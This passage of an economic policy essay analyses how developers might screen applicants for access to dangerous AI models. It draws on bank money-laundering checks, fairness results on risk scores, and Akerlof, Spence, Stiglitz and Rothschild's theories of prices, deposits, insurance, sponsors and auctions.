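H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. Suppose a dangerous applicant would do $1 billion of damage on average with the model, but 70 per cent of those refused would do the same damage with a model that anyone can download. Refusing a dangerous applicant then prevents $300 million of harm on average, so H is $300 million and the applicants who passed the check qualify. If a refusal only delays an attack, H is the value of the delay, for instance to defenders who use the time to repair the flaw. Similarly, B should include only the benefit that a refusal would take away, because a harmless applicant who can get nearly the same help elsewhere loses little by being turned away.

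This reasoning is easy to abuse. Each of five developers could truthfully say that a refused attacker would go to one of the other four. Each would then set H close to zero, although the five could prevent the harm by refusing together. A regulator writing a rule for all five should count the harm they could prevent together.

A developer's incentives also differ from society's interests. Most of the damage from a bad approval falls on strangers, which encourages the developer to approve too many people. But it earns only $240 a year from a $20-a-month subscriber, however valuable the model is to that person, so it also has a reason to refuse too many. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

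The figures for H are guesses, especially for disasters that have never happened, so the rule is more useful for showing what someone must believe to justify a decision. In this pool, approving everyone who passed makes sense only if H is below about $490 million. A developer that wants to approve them should be able to explain why it thinks H is below that figure, and an official who wants to refuse them should be able to explain why it isn't.

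### Whom to investigate

Refusing all the flagged applicants would deny harmless people $20 million of benefit, while having people investigate all 100,000 would cost far too much. Banks deal with this by checking everyone cheaply and investigating only what looks odd. In a 2020 report on 11 American banks, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they spent an average of $15 identifying and checking each new customer. Each report of suspicious activity cost between about $300 and $18,000, including the monitoring and investigation that led to it.

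Suppose investigating a flagged applicant takes ten hours and costs $600, and investigations clear 95 per cent of harmless applicants but also 5 per cent of dangerous ones. They would clear 1,900 harmless applicants and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones, so about 1 in 2,100 of those cleared would be dangerous. That is much lower than the 1 in 112 before investigation but still too high for a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. If the gatekeeper could offer only full access, it would have to refuse these people whatever the investigation found, so investigating them would waste money.

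A narrower tier makes the investigation worthwhile. If it cut H to $10 million and B to $8,000, the cut-off would be about 1 in 1,250, and the cleared applicants would qualify. The gain would be

1,900 × $8,000 − 0.9 × $10 million − 2,018 × $600 ≈ $5 million.

Investigators never see the two dangerous applicants who passed the initial check. It therefore makes sense to flag people more readily when a flag leads to an investigation rather than an immediate refusal, because a false alarm then mainly takes up reviewers' time.

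Reviewers may not be able to keep up with the flagged cases. If applications arrive evenly over a year, the initial check flags about 39 cases a week, while ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on casework can finish 30. By the end of the year the backlog is about 460 cases and a newly flagged applicant waits 15 weeks, which is far too long for a hospital under attack. The gatekeeper could let applicants use a limited tier while they wait, and review urgent defensive work first. Flagging only as many people as the staff can handle is tempting but worse, because the risk the gatekeeper accepts then depends on how many reviewers it employs.

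Language models could do some of the inexpensive checks. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for a person's name, reads the top ten results and scores the person's risk from 0 to 1. With three models, people under US sanctions scored between 0.73 and 0.86 on average, and a "clean" group scored below 0.03. But people on financial regulators' watchlists averaged only about 0.17, so the system was much better at recognising notorious people than moderately suspicious ones. The clean group consisted of computer scientists who publish a great deal, and searches for their names return pages of conference papers. The test therefore provides little evidence about false alarms for someone who has no web presence or shares a name with a fraudster.

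### False alerts in banks

Banks have long experience of searching for rare wrongdoing among ordinary customers. One of the community banks in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and reported nine, or 0.1 per cent of the alerts. On average, the banks spent 83 per cent of their suspicious activity reporting budget on monitoring and investigation, and about 7 per cent on completing and filing the reports. GAO warns that its 11 banks do not represent the whole industry.

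Larger banks do better but still review many alerts for each report. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of the reports at the banks that tracked this. The banks had labelled 2.36 million customers "high risk", and a median of about 6 per cent of these were reported that year. The institute lobbies for large banks, which would like lighter reporting duties.

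None of these percentages strictly measures how many alerts were correct. A report records a suspicion, and investigators may ignore a good report because they are busy. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the US government has no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its money-laundering investigations, so nobody can say exactly how many alerts were worth raising.

Suspicious activity reports are of some use to investigators. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the main subject was linked to such a report in nearly 80 per cent of criminal investigations by the US tax authority. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, emphasises that the reports started only 11.7 per cent of tax investigations. Both figures can be right if investigators mostly use the reports to build cases they have already opened. An AI gatekeeper's records might similarly help investigators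 after an attack, even if its flags rarely prevented one.

Better software can reduce false alerts, often by missing more crime. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares methods on 1.43 million benchmark transactions, about 1,700 of which were laundering. Simple rules raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions. A machine-learning model raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, but it missed the other 1,633 laundering transactions. An investigator would much prefer the model's alerts, but missing 96 per cent of the targets would be unacceptable to a gatekeeper worried about a single catastrophic user.

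Some offenders are easier to find than others. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that in live alerts about money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts, a set of existing rules was right 61 per cent of the time and a new system more than 89 per cent. Banks see many mules and learn how their accounts behave, which helps explain this accuracy. AI gatekeepers may reach similar accuracy with common abuses such as reselling access, but probably not with rare and skilled attackers.

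In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that banks direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. It accepted that a bank cannot detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Accepting some misses is sensible for money laundering, because one more laundered payment does limited harm, but not for access to a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

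### When banks drop whole groups of customers

A bank that finds checking too expensive can stop serving the people it would have to check. The US Treasury calls this de-risking. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary of the Treasury's strategy on the subject, the term means indiscriminately ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of assessing each one. The Treasury considers the practice inconsistent with its own rules, under which banks should judge risk case by case.

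*Debanked* (2024), by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, explains why banks close the accounts of risky-looking customers even though most of them are innocent. Fines for failing to stop money laundering can reach hundreds of millions of pounds or more, and finding out whether a customer is a criminal can cost more than the customer's business is worth. The IEA also claims there is no evidence that the rules reduce crime. The tax investigators' figures count somewhat against this, although they show only that the reports help with investigations.

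The same calculation would apply to a model developer, since even a $600 investigation costs more than two years' revenue from the $20-a-month subscriber. A developer that feared punishment for bad approvals would refuse flagged subscribers without investigating them, and society would lose $10,000 of benefit for each harmless subscriber refused.

Small customers suffer most because the cost of checking a customer doesn't fall with the customer's size. The trade publication TXF reports that vetting a small foreign bank costs as much as vetting a large one, or even more, and that this shuts out the most vulnerable banks. A banker it quotes adds that ending such a relationship is still a commercial decision, not the result of regulation alone. Checking also places a heavier burden on small institutions than on large ones. In GAO's study, compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses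 at the three smallest banks and 0.6 per cent at the three largest. Strict duties could similarly favour the biggest cloud providers.

Countries can lose access too. Two World Bank surveys in 2015 found de-risking in pockets around the world, with small countries especially exposed, notably in the Caribbean. Banks were closing the accounts of money-transfer companies and cutting links with banks abroad, according to the Center for Global Development's *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence* (2015). The surveys' evidence is imperfect and does not settle how much harm poorer countries suffered.

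Governments have struggled to stop de-risking by objecting to it. *US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking* describes the US Treasury's de-risking strategy, published in 2023, and the order on "fair banking" that the president signed in August 2025. A regulator of AI access would do better to lower the cost of individual checks and promise not to punish gatekeepers for a bad approval if they had investigated properly.

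### Nationality, employers and prestige

The gatekeeper can easily use nationality, employer or reputation in place of evidence it doesn't have. Suppose the pool of 100,000 consists of two nationalities, A and B, with 50,000 applicants each. If five applicants from A and 15 from B are dangerous, applicants from B are three times as likely to be dangerous, but 99.97 per cent of them are harmless.

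The ordinary check already prevents most of the harm that refusing all of B would prevent. Among those in B who pass it, the risk is about 3 in 100,000, well below the cut-off of 1 in 10,000 that applies when H is $100 million. Refusing them too would prevent $150 million of expected harm but lose about $490 million in benefit. If H were $1 billion, refusing them would prevent more harm than the benefit it lost, but the risk among members of group A who passed would also be slightly above the cut-off. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models used nationality as the only test, which could be justified only by a large difference in risk that no other check could detect.

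An employer is more informative, because it can confirm a project and discipline its staff. But relying on employers shuts out people who have none. Daybreak Red, OpenAI's least restricted tier, is closed to individuals, including independent researchers who have reported software flaws for years. A gatekeeper could let these researchers apply through a sponsor, such as a university or a software company that has fixed flaws they found. The sponsor would share responsibility for what they did with their access.

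Prestige is weak evidence that an applicant is safe. A famous university is easier to look up, but not necessarily safer. A start-up or a laboratory in a poor country may score badly only because it has no audited accounts or its country's company register is incomplete. The gatekeeper should record this as missing evidence and offer other ways to supply it, such as a video interview or a letter that a local regulator confirms directly. Otherwise, it will most often refuse the applicants who have the fewest alternatives.

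### Treating groups equally

Even a gatekeeper that ignores nationality can end up treating nationalities differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that it was calibrated within each group, so a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending in both. Both sides had their facts right. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that such a difference forces a conflict:

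false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) ÷ V] × share of dangerous people caught,

where p is now the group's base rate and V is the share of flagged people who are dangerous. If V and the share caught are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have more false alarms.

Groups A and B show how large the gap can be. The check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants in each.

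| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants | 5 of 50,000 | 15 of 50,000 |
| Harmless people flagged, if a flag means the same in both groups | 500 (1%) | 1,500 (3%) |
| Flagged people who are dangerous, if both groups have a 2% false-alarm rate | 0.45% | 1.3% |

The gatekeeper can flag harmless people in B three times as often as those in the other group, or it can accept that a flagged person in B is three times as likely to be dangerous. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A calibrated score cannot have both the same average for harmless people in each group and the same average for dangerous people in each group, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

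Reich and Vijaykumar showed that calibration and equal error rates can sometimes both be achieved if calibration is required only of the score, and equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. With an H of $100 million, the gatekeeper could use the 2 per cent false-alarm rate for both groups and still give everyone an accurate probability. Applicants who passed would have a risk of 1 in 100,000 in A and 3 in 100,000 in B, and those flagged would have the higher risks in the table. In both groups, the cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would fall between the two risks. With an H of $1 billion, the cut-off would be lower, and even applicants who passed would be over it in both groups. This fits the paper's general result that when one error costs vastly more than the other, the only decisions that meet both standards treat everyone alike. Safeguards that reduce H can therefore make fair treatment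 easier as well as allowing more approvals.

A real gatekeeper would struggle to apply any of this, because it doesn't know the base rate for each nationality and has too few cases to estimate it. But it can at least decide what happens to the people it flags. Unequal false-alarm rates are tolerable if a flagged person only has to answer a few questions, but if a flag means refusal, harmless people in group B are denied access because of what a few others might do.

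### Reasons and appeals

About 2,000 of the 2,018 flagged applicants are harmless, and they are often the only people who can show the gatekeeper that it has made a mistake. The gatekeeper should promptly tell applicants that they have been refused, what kind of problem led to the refusal, what evidence might change the decision, and how to appeal.

Current practice falls well short of this. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain or overturn a failed verification. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, an August 2026 post on the company's forum, a user says staff also ruled out retries and appeals. The user says they had asked only whether OpenAI had compared its record with that of Persona, the identity-checking service. In another post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports losing an account after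 pasting in the résumés of security specialists, then having the appeal rejected by form letter. Neither report is independently confirmed, but both describe errors that a person could probably settle in minutes.

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 account bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. In the second half, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about three for every hundred appeals. The low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the reviews were superficial. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected appeals to find out.

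Security is one reason not to tell applicants everything. An attacker who learns that a particular internet address or payment card caused the refusal will change it and apply again. Retries are also risky because a check can miss a dangerous applicant purely by chance. If that happens 10 per cent of the time, someone who applies five times under new names has a 41 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In some cases an explanation would also reveal an intelligence source or warn a suspect about an investigation. US law forbids banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports for much the same reason.

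This argument justifies secrecy about what made the gatekeeper suspicious, but not about what evidence was missing. Telling applicants "We could not confirm who owns your company" helps an honest applicant a great deal and an impostor very little, if the requested evidence is hard to fake. If the problem is a suspicious login pattern, the gatekeeper could say only that it has a security concern and let a senior reviewer hear the applicant's side. The gatekeeper could also let an applicant who brings new evidence try again, linking the new attempt to the old file.

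A different reviewer should decide each appeal, using evidence that the first one did not have, because the people who appeal may be riskier than those who don't. If all 18 dangerous applicants appealed but only half of the harmless ones did, the share of dangerous people would rise from 0.9 per cent of those flagged to 1.8 per cent of those appealing. Gatekeepers should also be careful about sharing lists of refused applicants. A shared list of all 2,018 flagged people would catch 18 attackers wherever they applied next, but it would also lead the rest of the industry to repeat one company's mistake about 2,000 harmless people.

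## Using prices, deposits and insurance to sort applicants

The checks described so far depend on what the gatekeeper can find out about applicants. Applicants know their own intentions, so a gatekeeper can also try to set terms that lead dangerous applicants to stay away or choose a different offer from harmless ones. The simplest such term is a price, but a price often deters harmless applicants more than dangerous ones.

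Suppose 1,000 people want access to a restricted model. (The figures in this and every worked example below are invented.) Ten of them are dangerous and value access at $50,000 each. The other 990 are harmless and value access at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. People buy access if it is worth more to them than it costs.

| Price | Harmless buyers | Dangerous buyers | Dangerous share |
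|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
| $1,000 | 891 | 10 | 1.1% |
| $5,000 | 495 | 10 | 2.0% |
| $9,000 | 99 | 10 | 9.2% |
| $10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Raising the price makes the pool worse by driving out harmless applicants, not by attracting more attackers, so the gatekeeper is left with the same expected harm and less benefit. A price would help if the dangerous applicants valued access least. If the ten dangerous applicants were bored teenagers who would pay at most $50, a $100 fee would remove all of them and only 1 per cent of the harmless applicants. Small fees may therefore be useful against nuisance accounts, but not against an extortionist who has planned an attack.

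### Why markets fail and banks ration

Economists have studied this problem since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described a used-car market in which only the sellers know which cars are bad. In a dollar version of the paper's example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If buyers could see each car's quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. Because they can't, all cars must have the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

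In access screening, as in insurance, the seller lacks information about the buyer. Akerlof argued that Americans over 65 found it hard to buy medical insurance because insurers could not solve the problem by charging more. In his account, a higher premium drives away the healthy and leaves the people who are surest they will need treatment, so there may be no premium at which an insurer can break even.

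Banks face a version of this when more people want loans than they can fund. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains why they may prefer to turn people away rather than raise interest rates until enough borrowers give up. In their basic model, all projects have the same average return but some are riskier, and the bank cannot tell which. Borrowers have limited liability, so a borrower whose project fails loses no more than the collateral.

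Imagine that each project needs a $100 loan, with no collateral. Safe projects always return $120, while risky ones return $240 half the time and nothing otherwise. Safe borrowers leave once the interest rate passes 20 per cent, because they would have nothing left after repaying. Risky borrowers stay until it reaches 140 per cent, because they pay only if they succeed. If 90 per cent of the borrowers are safe, a bank that charges 20 per cent gets back, on average,

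0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × 0.5 × $120 = $114 per loan.

At 30 per cent only the risky borrowers are left, and the bank gets back 0.5 × $130, or $65. It would have to charge more than 128 per cent to do as well as it did at 20 per cent. Even a rate that high would not be worth charging if each default also cost the bank $14 in legal bills, a kind of cost that Stiglitz and Weiss include in one version of the model. So the bank turns to credit rationing, keeping its rate at 20 per cent and refusing some applicants who look identical to those it accepts, even if they offer to pay more.

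A higher interest rate can also change what borrowers do with the money. Stiglitz and Weiss show that if the rate rises, a borrower who is undecided between two projects will choose the one more likely to end in bankruptcy, because they are less likely to end up paying the extra interest on it.

The result depends on the form of the contract. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) acknowledges that later work showed rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs raised money by selling shares instead of borrowing. A shareholder gets part of the $240 when a risky project succeeds, whereas a lender gets only the agreed repayment. Under different assumptions, markets for shares can have rationing too.

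The access example has a similar result for a different reason. Stiglitz and Weiss's risky borrowers tolerate a high price because they often escape paying it. The attacker pays the whole price in advance, so limited liability plays no part. He stays because access is worth more to him than to anyone else.

A bank stops raising its interest rate when doing so would reduce its own return. But a developer that raised its price from $1,000 to $5,000 would increase its revenue from $901,000 to about $2.5 million, even though the dangerous share of its customers would nearly double. The developer has no commercial reason to ration access unless the law or fear for its reputation makes it bear some of the harm.

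### Signals that cost attackers more

A gatekeeper can ask for something that harmless applicants find easier to provide than harmful ones do, instead of charging everyone the same. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) developed this idea for employers who cannot tell how productive a job applicant will be. He distinguished signals, such as education, which applicants can change by spending time, effort or money, from indices, such as age, which they cannot choose.

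In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A given amount of education, y, costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't bother with education if

2 − y* < 1,

and more productive ones get it if

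2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive, even if education taught them nothing.

Any y* in that range separates the groups, so the employer may demand far more education than it needs to. This can leave everyone worse off than having no signal. If half the workers are in each group and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. A gatekeeper that keeps adding certificates to its application form could likewise leave honest applicants worse off without learning anything more about them.

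Spence's two groups also gain equally from the higher wage, but attackers may gain much more from approval than harmless applicants do. If access is worth $5,000 to a harmless researcher and $50,000 to an attacker, a useful signal must cost the researcher less than $5,000 and the attacker more than $50,000. It must therefore cost the attacker over ten times as much, whereas twice as much was enough in Spence's example. The five-year record of reported software flaws discussed earlier might meet that standard.

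### Menus that trade privacy for capability

An insurer can learn about its customers by offering a choice of policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, assume that customers dislike risk and differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know but insurers do not. They also assume that insurers compete freely and that each customer can buy only one policy.

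Under these assumptions a single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Low-risk customers would take it and high-risk ones would stay, so the original insurer would lose money. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price and low-risk ones buy partial cover at a low price. The partial policy must cover so little that high-risk customers don't want it.

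For example, suppose each customer has $20,000 and might lose $10,000 of it. The chance of loss is 5 per cent for low-risk customers and 20 per cent for high-risk ones, so full cover at a fair price costs $500 for the first group and $2,000 for the second. Under a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk (logarithmic utility), the cheaper policy can cover just under $2,200 of the loss before high-risk customers start choosing it. Low-risk customers therefore go without most of the cover they would like, and high-risk customers gain nothing from that restriction.

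The arrangement breaks down when high-risk customers are rare. If they were only 5 per cent of the market, full cover for everyone would cost an insurer an average of $575 per customer. A rival could sell it for $580, and both groups would prefer it to what they had. But a single policy cannot last either, so the market has no stable outcome. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) note that this model often has no equilibrium while Spence's has far too many, and that in both models people differ in only one respect. *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) presents a later version in which insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose, and an equilibrium always exists.

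A developer could offer a menu in which recipients give up privacy for capability. On the private plan, it would keep no record of what they typed but would block dangerous requests. On the monitored plan, it would block less but log and review their work. Take a harmless researcher who would gain $6,000 from the extra capability and dislikes monitoring as much as losing $1,000. She chooses the monitored plan. An attacker would gain $50,000 if he succeeded and lose $20,000 if the developer caught him first. With a chance s of being caught, he prefers the private plan if

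(1 − s) × $50,000 < s × $20,000,

which requires s to be above 71 per cent. If monitoring caught only 30 per cent of attackers, he would choose the monitored plan too, and the menu would not sort anyone.

Some harmless people will choose the private plan even when the menu works. A hospital may be unable to share patient data, and a company may be guarding a trade secret, so choosing privacy is poor evidence of bad intentions. The menu is useful because it limits what people on the private plan can do, so the developer doesn't need to treat them as suspects.

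Rothschild and Stiglitz call their assumption of one policy per customer "objectionable", and such a limit is even harder to enforce for AI access. An attacker could use a monitored account for harmless work and a private one for the attack, or buy each from a different developer. Competition is also a problem because dangerous applicants are rare, like the high-risk customers in the unstable insurance market. A rival developer could offer everyone the full model without monitoring, and harmless customers would gladly switch. Menus therefore probably need a minimum standard that applies to all developers.

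### Deposits

A deposit costs an attacker more than a harmless recipient, because the attacker expects to lose it. Return to the 1,000 applicants and suppose that, instead of paying a fee, each recipient hands over a deposit D for a year. The gatekeeper keeps it if it detects misuse. Tying up the money costs 5 per cent of D, and the gatekeeper wrongly keeps 0.1 per cent of harmless recipients' deposits. If it detects misuse with probability q, dangerous applicants will stay away when

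(q + 0.05) × D > $50,000.

A harmless recipient's expected cost is (0.05 + 0.001) × D. The following table shows the smallest deposits that would deter the attackers.

| Chance of detecting misuse (q) | Deposit | Cost to a harmless recipient | Harmless applicants who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $333,333 | $17,000 | None |
| 25% | $166,667 | $8,500 | 15% |
| 50% | $90,909 | $4,636 | 54% |
| 80% | $58,824 | $3,000 | 70% |

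A non-refundable fee high enough to deter these attackers would drive away every harmless applicant, so a deposit is much better than the fee when detection is good, but no better when detection is poor. Most of the gain comes from raising q, and a gatekeeper that could detect 80 per cent of misuse would already be fairly safe if it could also stop the misuse in time.

To deter an attacker, the deposit has to match what the attacker stands to gain, which may be much less than the harm. A forfeited deposit of $58,824 would cover little of the victims' losses from a $100 million attack, so compensating them needs a separate arrangement.

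The gatekeeper should not keep forfeited deposits, because that would give it a reason to find misuse where there was none. At q = 0.8, raising the rate of wrongful forfeiture from 0.1 to 5 per cent would increase a harmless recipient's cost from $3,000 to about $5,900, and only 41 per cent of harmless recipients would stay. An independent arbitrator could decide disputed cases, and forfeited deposits could go to a fund for victims.

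Three kinds of attacker are especially hard to deter with deposits:

- **State-backed groups.** A government that valued access at $10 million would pay any deposit below about $11.8 million, even with detection at 80 per cent. A deposit that size would cost each harmless recipient $600,000.
- **People with nothing of their own to lose.** Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they have too little money for a court to collect. Cash in advance seems to solve this, but an attacker can borrow the deposit through a shell company and let the company go bankrupt, which leaves the loss with the lender. If the gatekeeper accepts a promise to pay instead of cash, the threat is emptier still.
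- **People who don't expect to be caught.** With q at 2 per cent, the deposit would have to be about $714,000 and would cost a harmless recipient over $36,000. An attacker who can delay the damage until after the gatekeeper returns the deposit is in an even better position.

Some attackers also don't care about money, including anyone who expects to die in the attack.

Stiglitz and Weiss also found that requiring more collateral can attract riskier borrowers, even though in their main model it makes any given borrower choose a safer project. Wealthier people can offer more collateral and tend to take bigger risks, since some of them became wealthy through gambles that paid off. Similarly, a deposit of $58,824 is easier for a front company with a rich backer to raise than for a small charity. The table assumes that everyone can raise money at 5 per cent. A start-up that has to borrow at 20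 per cent would pay about $11,800 in interest on the same deposit, which is more than access is worth to any harmless applicant in the example.

An up-front payment partly selects for applicants who have cash that month. Adams, Einav and Levin (2009), in *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, studied a large company that sold cars to people with poor credit. Purchases were very sensitive to the required down payment, and demand rose sharply in the season when Americans receive their tax rebates, though a rebate does not make someone a safer borrower. The borrowers most likely to default wanted the largest loans (adverse selection), but pricing loans by risk greatly reduced this problem. Default also rose with loan size, which Adams and colleagues attribute to moral hazard. That gives lenders a reason to cap loans, and developers a similar reason to cap a new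 recipient's use.

### Separating selection from conduct

If people who pay more for access misuse it more often, the higher price may have selected for people who were already more likely to misuse it. Or ordinary people may have turned to misuse because of the price, for example by reselling access to recover the cost. Better screening would help only in the first case.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated adverse selection from moral hazard in an experiment with a South African lender that charged 200 per cent a year on a typical loan. The lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and the lender approved 4,348. After approval, 41 per cent of the successful applicants learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. Separately, the lender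 promised a randomly chosen 47 per cent the same rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

Borrowers who accept a high interest rate and then get a surprise reduction face the same terms as borrowers who agreed to the low rate from the start. If the first group defaults more often, the high offer must have attracted riskier people. Borrowers who accepted the high rate but got no reduction responded to the same offer as those who did, so any difference in default between these two groups must come from the rate they actually paid.

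Promising borrowers good terms in future had the clearest effect, cutting default by 13 to 21 per cent depending on how Karlan and Zinman measured it. For instance, about 12 per cent of loans went to the lender's collections staff, and the promise lowered that share by 2.5 percentage points. The rate borrowers actually paid had a weaker effect. Borrowers who had accepted offers at higher rates defaulted slightly more on every measure, but the difference was never statistically significant.

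Selection may still matter despite this result. The lender already knew these clients and had excluded those with poor records, and its first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often as its repeat ones. It also wrote to 3,000 strangers, but only one took out a loan. A high offered rate might also attract people with riskier plans who intend to work harder at repaying, and the two effects could cancel out. In Karlan and Zinman's model, a higher rate can even attract safer borrowers if the consequences of default are severe enough for people whose projects fail.

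The experiment suggests that gatekeepers should reward continued good conduct. A developer could promise recipients faster approval for its next model after a year without violations, which, unlike a deposit, would cost a start-up nothing in advance. The incentive would work best on people who might become careless or resell their access. It would do little to deter someone who needs the model for a single attack, because that person has no use for faster approval later.

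### When an insurer's price is informative

A government could require anyone with powerful chips or models to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm to others that the policyholder is legally liable for. In theory, the insurer would then do much of the screening by inspecting applicants, charging more for bad security and refusing the riskiest applicants. A regulator could also use the premium as an estimate of risk, made by an insurer with its own money at stake.

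Compulsory insurance prevents low-risk recipients from keeping their access but dropping their cover when premiums rise, which addresses one of Akerlof's worries. He made a similar argument for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Harmless applicants could still give up access, as in the pricing example.

The premium gives information only about losses the insurer would have to pay. Two cloud providers might each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, where one disaster would cost $10 million and the other $1 billion. If both policies pay at most $10 million, the expected claim is $10,000 for each provider, and a competitive insurer would charge them about the same, even though the expected harm is $10,000 for the first and $1 million for the second.

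Liability insurance generally excludes harm that policyholders cause on purpose, so a recipient's premium mostly reflects its risk of causing harm through carelessness. An extortionist with excellent security might get a lower quote than a careless university laboratory. A policy held by the developer or cloud provider could be more useful, because a customer's attack is not deliberate harm by the policyholder. The insurer would want to know how well the policyholder checks its customers.

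The insurer also needs a way to estimate the risk. It can learn from experience about common losses, such as privacy breaches or a chatbot's bad advice, but its record of AI-assisted epidemics is no better than the gatekeeper's. It also can't easily spread such risks. Rothschild and Stiglitz limit their model to risks that an insurer can average out over many customers, and they give nuclear war, floods and plague as examples of risks that it can't. Similarly, a flaw in one widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

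Insurers have responded to this uncertainty partly by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI for some professional and directors' policies. Because such exclusions are optional, two companies that both say they are insured may have very different protection. There are also specialist policies, such as the one Armilla began offering through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies are mainly for businesses whose AI makes mistakes, and might not pay the victims of a customer who deliberately used a model to cause harm.

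A regulator should therefore check what a policy covers before drawing conclusions from its price. The price is most informative when the insurer has inspected the applicant, has data on similar losses, can charge different customers different amounts, and would pay for most of the harm. If every member of a trade association pays the same premium, it doesn't show how risky any one of them is. A refusal to insure is ambiguous, because the insurer may have found something wrong or may have no data. If a government promises to pay claims above some limit, the premium will also leave out losses above that limit, including those from the worst disasters.

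### Sponsors who answer for an applicant

Somebody who knows the applicant may be a better judge than an insurer. Akerlof noticed that village moneylenders in India charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent interest when the big city banks' best rates were between 6 and 10 per cent. An outsider who borrowed in the city and lent in the village, hoping to profit from the difference, would probably have attracted all the bad borrowers. The moneylender knew his neighbours and could easily make them repay.

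The universities and software companies suggested earlier as sponsors for independent researchers may have similar knowledge, but their word is worth more if they lose something when they are wrong. Suppose that a sponsor gains $2,000 from a colleague's approval and pays a penalty F if the gatekeeper detects misuse, which happens half the time. It will sponsor anyone whose risk of misuse, p, satisfies

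p × 0.5 × F < $2,000.

With a $200,000 penalty, the sponsor will vouch for people it thinks have up to a 2 per cent chance of misusing access. That may be good enough for a cheap model with tight limits. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 would require a $40 million penalty, which few universities would accept for one researcher. Losing the right to sponsor anyone else may be a more practical threat, especially for an institution with many staff who need access.

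Sponsorship is less fair to applicants without connections. Akerlof describes how investors in India, afraid of being cheated, relied on managing firms with good reputations or on members of their own community. Trusted firms could charge extra because of their reputation, and outsiders struggled to raise money. Sponsors of AI access might similarly favour former students and friends, or sell their endorsement. A gatekeeper can limit these problems by approving many kinds of sponsor, capping how many people each may endorse, and letting applicants without a sponsor apply directly. It should still check identities itself, because a sponsor can be fooled or bribed.

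### Auctions and lotteries

A government that limits the number of permits also has to decide who gets them. Economists often favour auctions, which give scarce things to the people who value them most. This is a problem when attackers are hidden among the applicants, because they may value a permit more than legitimate applicants do.

In an auction of 100 permits among the same 1,000 applicants, the ten dangerous applicants outbid everyone else, and the other 90 permits go to the harmless applicants who value them most, at a price of about $9,100. Ten per cent of the permit holders are then dangerous. A lottery would, on average, give permits to one dangerous applicant and 99 harmless ones.

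| | Dangerous recipients | Harmless recipients | Value to harmless recipients, before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 10 | 90 | about $859,000 |
| Lottery | 1 | 99 | about $495,000 |

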